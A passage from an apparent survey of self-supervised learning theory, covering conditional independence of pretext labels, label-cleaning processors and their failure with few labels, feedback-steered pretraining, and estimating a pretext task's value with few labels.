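In an example from Lee and colleagues, the downstream label y is the type of scene in a photo (desert, forest or sea), the pretext label z is the background colour, and the input x is the rest of the photo. Someone who knows that a photo shows a forest can already guess that the background is green, and the other details of the photo hardly improve the guess. So x and z are nearly conditionally independent given y, meaning that once y is known, x gives almost no further information about z. Since x helps to predict the colour almost only by revealing the type of scene, a network that predicts the colour well has to work out the scene type, although it never receives that label.

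The proof takes one line. Under squared error, the best prediction of z is its average given x:

ψ(x) = E[ z | x ] = Σ over classes y of P(y | x) · E[ z | y ]

If x and the pretext label are conditionally independent given the class y, each class's average pretext label is a vector that is the same for every x. The prediction ψ(x) is then the average of these vectors, weighted by the probability of each class given x. If no class's vector is a weighted sum of the others, a linear layer can recover the class probabilities from ψ(x). A linear probe on ψ(x) can then match the best possible predictor of y, however complicated the relation between x and y.

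The theory also covers how many labels the probe needs, which Teng and colleagues summarise for Gaussian variables, ignoring logarithmic factors. Without pretraining, the number of labels grows with the dimension of x. With a conditionally independent pretext label, it grows only with the dimension of y, which for classification is the number of classes. If the condition fails, it grows with the dimension of z, because the features also contain information that z shares with x but is irrelevant to y. In one of their synthetic datasets, x has 100 dimensions, z has 80 and y has 5, so a pretext task that breaks the condition only slightly reduces the number of labels needed.

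### A toy example

Let x = (a, b), where a and b are independent numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the downstream label be y = a. The quality of the features depends on what the program uses as z.

| Pretext label z | Learned feature | Weights to learn downstream | Variance of y lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| a plus random noise | a | 1 | none |
| (a, b) | (a, b) | 2 | none |
| a + b | a + b | 1 | half |
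| b | b | 1 | all |

In the first row, the network can't predict the noise, so its best prediction is a, and the probe is perfect. Given a, the input provides no further information about z, so the condition holds.

In the second row, the features still contain a, but the probe has to learn to give b a weight of zero, which requires one extra label here. If x contained 98 more independent numbers, regression on the raw input would need 100 examples to determine its 100 weights, and pretraining on (a, b) would reduce this to two.

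The third row is worse because no number of labels can remove its error. The features mix the useful number, a, with the useless one, b, and a linear layer can't separate them. The best guess of a from the sum a + b is half the sum, which leaves an error of a − (a + b)/2 = (a − b)/2, with a variance of 1/2.

### When the condition holds only roughly

Real pretext tasks rarely meet the condition exactly. Lee and colleagues give the example of filling in the front of a building from the rest of the photo. The label "building" doesn't settle what the front looks like, but the architectural style and the positions of the windows go a long way. Their general theorem therefore allows for hidden variables of this kind, and for some dependence that remains even then. Up to constants and logarithms, the error of the probe is at most

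σ² · d_z / n + (ε_CI² + ε_pre²) / β²

where n is the number of labelled examples, d_z is the dimension of z and σ² is the noise in the labels. ε_pre measures how far the network falls short of the best solution to the pretext task. ε_CI compares two predictions of z, one from x directly and one that uses only what x reveals about y and the hidden variables, and it is zero if the two always agree. β measures how strongly z reflects the classes. More labels shrink the first term only. Lee and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning the features may be necessary to remove the rest.

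The bound is a rather crude way to compare tasks. In the toy example, ε_CI² is 1 and β is the same whether z = (a, b) or z = a + b, yet the first choice loses nothing and the second loses half the variance. Lee and colleagues state that approximate conditional independence is sufficient for a useful pretext task, so a task that violates it may still work.

They tested the theory on synthetic data by mixing more and more of x into z. As predicted, the probe's error rose in proportion to ε_CI and to the number of classes. They also used American school yearbook portraits from 1905 to 2013. The network filled in the face from the outer rim of the portrait, and a linear model then predicted the year from the filled-in face. With few labels, this beat both a linear model on the raw pixels and a ResNet-18 trained directly on the rim. The condition can't hold exactly here because, for example, the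 sitter's sex shows in both the face and the rim.

The independence assumption fits text more naturally. In a topic model, a document is a mixture of topics, and each word is drawn independently from that mixture. If x is the first half of a document and z is the word counts of the second half, the two halves are independent once the mixture is known, and the number of labels needed grows only with the number of topics. Words in real sentences, however, are not drawn independently. Lee and colleagues also extend the argument to view matching, where the second view replaces z and the network learns which function of it to predict. The recoverability theory discussed earlier covers that case more directly.

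### Why rotation doesn't fit

Lee and colleagues list rotation and jigsaw among the reconstruction-based methods they set out to study, but the theorem is of little help in understanding either. To separate k classes, the average pretext labels of the classes must be linearly independent, so the pretext label needs at least k dimensions. Rotation has only four possible labels, too few to meet this condition for ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

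The program picks the rotation angle without looking at the photo, so the average rotation label is (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼) for dogs, buses and every other class. The class vectors are therefore identical, which makes it impossible to undo the mixture even with two classes. The rotated image is also not independent of the angle once the class is known, because one can see which way up the dog is. Jigsaw has both problems, with the order of the tiles in place of the angle.

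A linear probe on rotation features can still distinguish many of those classes, so the useful information probably comes from the hidden layers. Lee and colleagues' main analysis uses the prediction of z itself as the representation and leaves networks with a separate encoder and decoder to an extension. For rotation, that prediction would be four probabilities, from which no linear probe could sort 1,000 classes. Practitioners instead keep the encoder's much longer vector, and the main theorem doesn't cover the information about dogs that the encoder extracts while predicting the angle. Wang, Hu and colleagues' account, in which knowing the class makes the angle easier to find, explains such tasks better.

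Colorization fits the theory much better, because a photo's colours depend on what it shows and the output is large. Its features still did worse than rotation's on the ImageNet probe with ResNet-50. This doesn't refute the theorem, which gives only a sufficient condition. Colour may also reflect the class too weakly (cars come in every colour), which would make β small. But the result does show that ranking pretext tasks by how close they look to conditional independence is unreliable.

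### Cleaning the pretext data with labels

If the trouble is that x and z share irrelevant information, a natural repair is to remove it first. Teng and colleagues studied this repair. A function f, which they call a processor, transforms x before pretraining starts, and f should have two properties. Given y, f(x) should be uncorrelated with z, and f(x) should still predict y as well as possible. Both involve y, so training f takes some of the labelled downstream data. The loss is

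L(f) = E‖ y − W₁ f(x) ‖² − λ · E‖ z − W₂ f(x) ‖²

where W₁ and W₂ are the best linear layers for their respective targets. The minus sign rewards f for predicting z *badly*. With unlimited data and a suitable λ, Teng and colleagues prove that there are data distributions for which minimising this loss gives a processor with both properties.

Their main theorem covers the case where the number of labelled examples used to train f grows more slowly than the dimension of f(x). In that case, for at least one of those same distributions, every processor that minimises the training loss lacks one of the two properties, even with infinitely many unlabelled examples. Adding labels for the later downstream step can't recover information that f has already discarded.

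In the toy example, take z = (a, b) and y = a again, and add to x a third number c that is independent of a and b. The right processor outputs a. It predicts y perfectly and leaves b unexplained, so its loss is 0 − λ = −λ. A processor that outputs c predicts neither label, so its loss is 1 − 2λ, which is worse as long as λ is below 1. But with only one labelled example, a linear layer can always scale c to match y exactly. The first term of the loss then vanishes for c too, and its training loss falls to −2λ. This is lower than −λ, so training picks c and discards a, which determines y.

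The same failure occurs with more labels when f(x) has more dimensions, because a linear layer on d numbers can fit about d examples regardless of what the numbers mean. Teng and colleagues show that other loss functions of the same general shape fail too. A further theorem replaces the dimension of f(x) with the capacity of the model, which is roughly the number of arbitrary labels it can fit. For a two-layer network, the capacity is at least a quarter of the number of neurons, so larger networks need more labels before the cleaning is safe.

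The experimental results are less clear-cut than the theorem. On the 100-dimensional synthetic data, cleaning with a processor that output five numbers beat ordinary pretraining when the processor was trained on 20 to 40 labelled examples. With only 15, the error was lowest when the processor's output had exactly as many dimensions as y, and rose when it had more.

On CIFAR-10, with rotation as the pretext task, cleaning greatly reduced accuracy. Ordinary rotation pretraining gave 74.3% accuracy. Putting a processor in front reduced this to 42.5% when the processor's training used 1,000 labelled images and 44.5% when it used 15,000. With 15,000 images, raising λ from 0.001 to 1 reduced accuracy further, to 23.9%. Doubling the size of the network raised accuracy to 77.9% with ordinary pretraining but lowered it to 38.7% with cleaning at the smallest λ.

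The direction of these effects agrees with the theory, but a shortage of labels doesn't easily explain their size, since fifteen times as many labels recovered only two points of a gap of more than 30. A network may be able to memorise 15,000 labels as easily as 1,000, in which case both numbers are below the threshold. The procedure also froze the first half of the network before rotation training began, which alone could have lowered performance considerably.

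### Steering pretraining by feedback

Since then, two groups have reported gains from using downstream labels to adjust pretraining. In *Value-Based Pre-Training With Downstream Feedback*, Ke and Fanti (2026) continue pretraining an already pretrained model on unlabelled data, while a much smaller network, the task designer, sets the pretext task. For a language model, the task designer spreads the target for the next word over a few plausible candidates instead of putting all the weight on the true one. For an image encoder, it selects the masks or views.

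The designer learns from a small labelled set, the feedback set. Let g_pre be the gradient of the pretext loss for a batch of unlabelled data and g_down the gradient of the downstream loss on some feedback examples. After one small training step of size η on the pretext task,

L_down(after) ≈ L_down(before) − η · (g_down · g_pre)

so the product g_down · g_pre estimates how much the step helps downstream. The designer trains to make this product large. The main model then takes an ordinary step on the pretext task as designed, and g_down never updates its weights.

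In the language experiments, the feedback set was 1,024 problems from GSM8K, a collection of school-level maths word problems, and the unlabelled data was mathematical text. For the image encoder DINOv3, feedback came from small labelled sets for segmentation and depth. Steered and ordinary runs got the same total computing time, which for the steered runs included the time used by the designer.

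| Model | Test | Ordinary | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5, 0.5 billion weights | GSM8K (%) | 19.2 | 22.7 |
| Qwen1.5, 4 billion | GSM8K (%) | 56.5 | 59.0 |
| Qwen1.5, 7 billion | GSM8K (%) | 65.3 | 66.2 |
| DINOv3, large | Segmentation (ADE20K) | 51.3 | 52.5 |
| DINOv3, large | Depth error (lower is better) | 0.575 | 0.552 |
| DINOv3, large | ImageNet probe (%) | 84.1 | 84.6 |

A single run with another small model, Qwen2.5, gained 7.4 points. Controls on the 4-billion-weight model suggest that the content of the feedback matters. Replacing g_down with random vectors gave 54.3%, worse than ordinary pretraining, and spreading the targets evenly gave 54.6%. But using the model's own predictions as soft targets, without any feedback, gave 57.6%, nearly half of the gain. The gain shrank from 2.5 points to 0.8 after Ke and Fanti removed text resembling the test problems from the unlabelled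 data. That is less than the spread between runs in the main experiment.

Zakarias and Tan (2026), in *A Light Bilevel Refinement Aligns Self-Supervised Representations for Stronger Task-Specific Learning*, insert a short stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. It keeps two copies of the adjustable weights. One copy, θ_P, trains on the pretext task with a penalty for moving away from the other:

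θ_P* = the θ_P that minimises L_pretext(θ_P) + (λ/2) · ‖θ_P − θ_D‖²

The other copy, θ_D, trains on the downstream labels, and its loss measures how well both θ_D and θ_P* do on the downstream task. This is a bilevel problem, because solving for θ_D depends on the solution for θ_P. The downstream labels move θ_D towards weights from which pretext training learns useful features, and fine-tuning then starts from θ_P*. An earlier version adjusted all the weights, which took a great deal of compute for large networks. The new one freezes the pretrained network and adjusts only LoRA modules, small matrices added to some of its layers. It also approximates the gradient with less compute, which made it more than ten times faster on the largest network tested.

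The table shows the results for that network, a vision transformer pretrained with MAE. The scores are percentages averaged over eight runs.

| Dataset | Fine-tuning only | Refinement, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Pets | 95.2 | 95.5 |
| Textures | 75.8 | 76.7 |
| VOC 2007 | 86.5 | 87.3 |
| Flowers | 96.0 | 97.2 |
| Birds | 85.9 | 87.2 |
| Aircraft | 80.4 | 87.1 |

Most gains were about a point, but the gain on aircraft was much larger. Refinement also helped on all six datasets with the two smaller networks, though the smallest gained only 2.1 points on aircraft. The table compares refinement with fine-tuning alone, so some of the gain may come from the extra training.

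### Whether the results conflict

They don't conflict logically, because Teng and colleagues prove only that cleaning fails for some distribution, and it can still succeed on others. But the mechanism behind their theorem might also affect the newer methods, which have few labels too. A language model with half a billion weights could surely memorise 1,024 maths problems, so by the capacity argument it should be at risk of the same failure.

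The main difference seems to be what the labels can change. Teng's processor is trained to predict z badly, and only the labels stop it from erasing y along with z, so y is unprotected when there are too few labels. In both newer methods, the network still minimises the pretext loss, so even with poor feedback the model does more or less ordinary pretraining.

These methods also start from a trained network and allow only limited changes. Zakarias and Tan train weights directly on the labels, as fine-tuning would, but they train only small modules and add a penalty that ties the two copies together. In Ke and Fanti's method, the main model can't memorise the feedback problems because it never trains on them. The designer could still overfit to them, but it can only adjust the targets, and the true next word is always among the candidates.

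Teng and colleagues' worry appeared in a milder form. The smallest Qwen1.5 model gained 3.5 points on GSM8K and lost 3.1 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, while the larger models barely changed on MMLU. Random feedback was worse than no feedback. Ke and Fanti's guarantee covers only a single training step, so a long run could still drift toward a bad solution. A useful test of either method would be to reduce the number of labels until the gains disappear.

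### Estimating a task's value before training

These methods improve a pretext task that has already been chosen, but they don't help choose one. Conditional independence is hard to check in advance because it depends on the missing labels. *Quantitative Estimation of Target Task Performance from Unsupervised Pretext Task* (August 2025) proposes a test that needs only a handful of labels and avoids the full downstream test. Scores such as RankMe also avoid the full test, but they need a trained encoder.

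The method treats every pretext task as an assumption about the data. Matching rotated views, for example, assumes that rotating a photo doesn't change its class, which is fine for flowers and wrong for a handwritten 6. Three quantities then determine how much the task can help:

- Learnability is the share of inputs on which the model satisfies the assumption after training on the pretext task.
- Reliability is the share of those inputs for which the assumption is actually true, given their real labels.
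- Completeness is the share of the remaining inputs that the model also classifies correctly. A model can satisfy a true assumption and still be wrong, because many wrong answers satisfy it too.

The estimated accuracy is the product of the three values. If they are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the estimate is about 0.50. The product is a lower limit on accuracy because it leaves out any inputs on which the model breaks the assumption but still gives the right answer.

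To measure the three quantities, the researchers train one model briefly on the pretext task with a small unlabelled sample and another on the few labelled examples. The second model's predictions stand in for the missing labels. Reliability is how often these predictions respect the assumption. Completeness is how often the two models agree when the pretext model assigns each input to the class whose average features are closest to the input's.

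The test covered 115 tasks made from 11 augmentations at various strengths. With five labelled and 50 unlabelled images per class on CIFAR-10, the correlation between the estimates and accuracy was 0.820 after full pretraining and fine-tuning, and 0.785 when the pretext and downstream tasks were trained together. The next table shows how well parts of the formula predicted accuracy in the first case.

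| Quantities used | Correlation with measured accuracy |
|---|---|
| Learnability | 0.224 |
| Reliability | 0.704 |
| Completeness | 0.727 |
| Reliability and completeness | 0.808 |
| All three | 0.820 |

Learnability is the only one of the three that needs no labels, but it is nearly useless on its own and adds almost nothing to the other two. This is consistent with evidence that pretext accuracy is a poor guide to feature quality.

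A correlation of 0.82 means that the estimates account for about two thirds of the variation in accuracy between tasks. That is probably enough to avoid a bad task, but part of the correlation comes from the measured accuracies falling mostly into a good group and a bad group. All 115 tasks also trained the model to give the same output for two altered copies of an image. None trained it to predict rotation, tile order or colours, so the benchmark doesn't show whether the method would have identified the handcrafted tasks that transferred badly.
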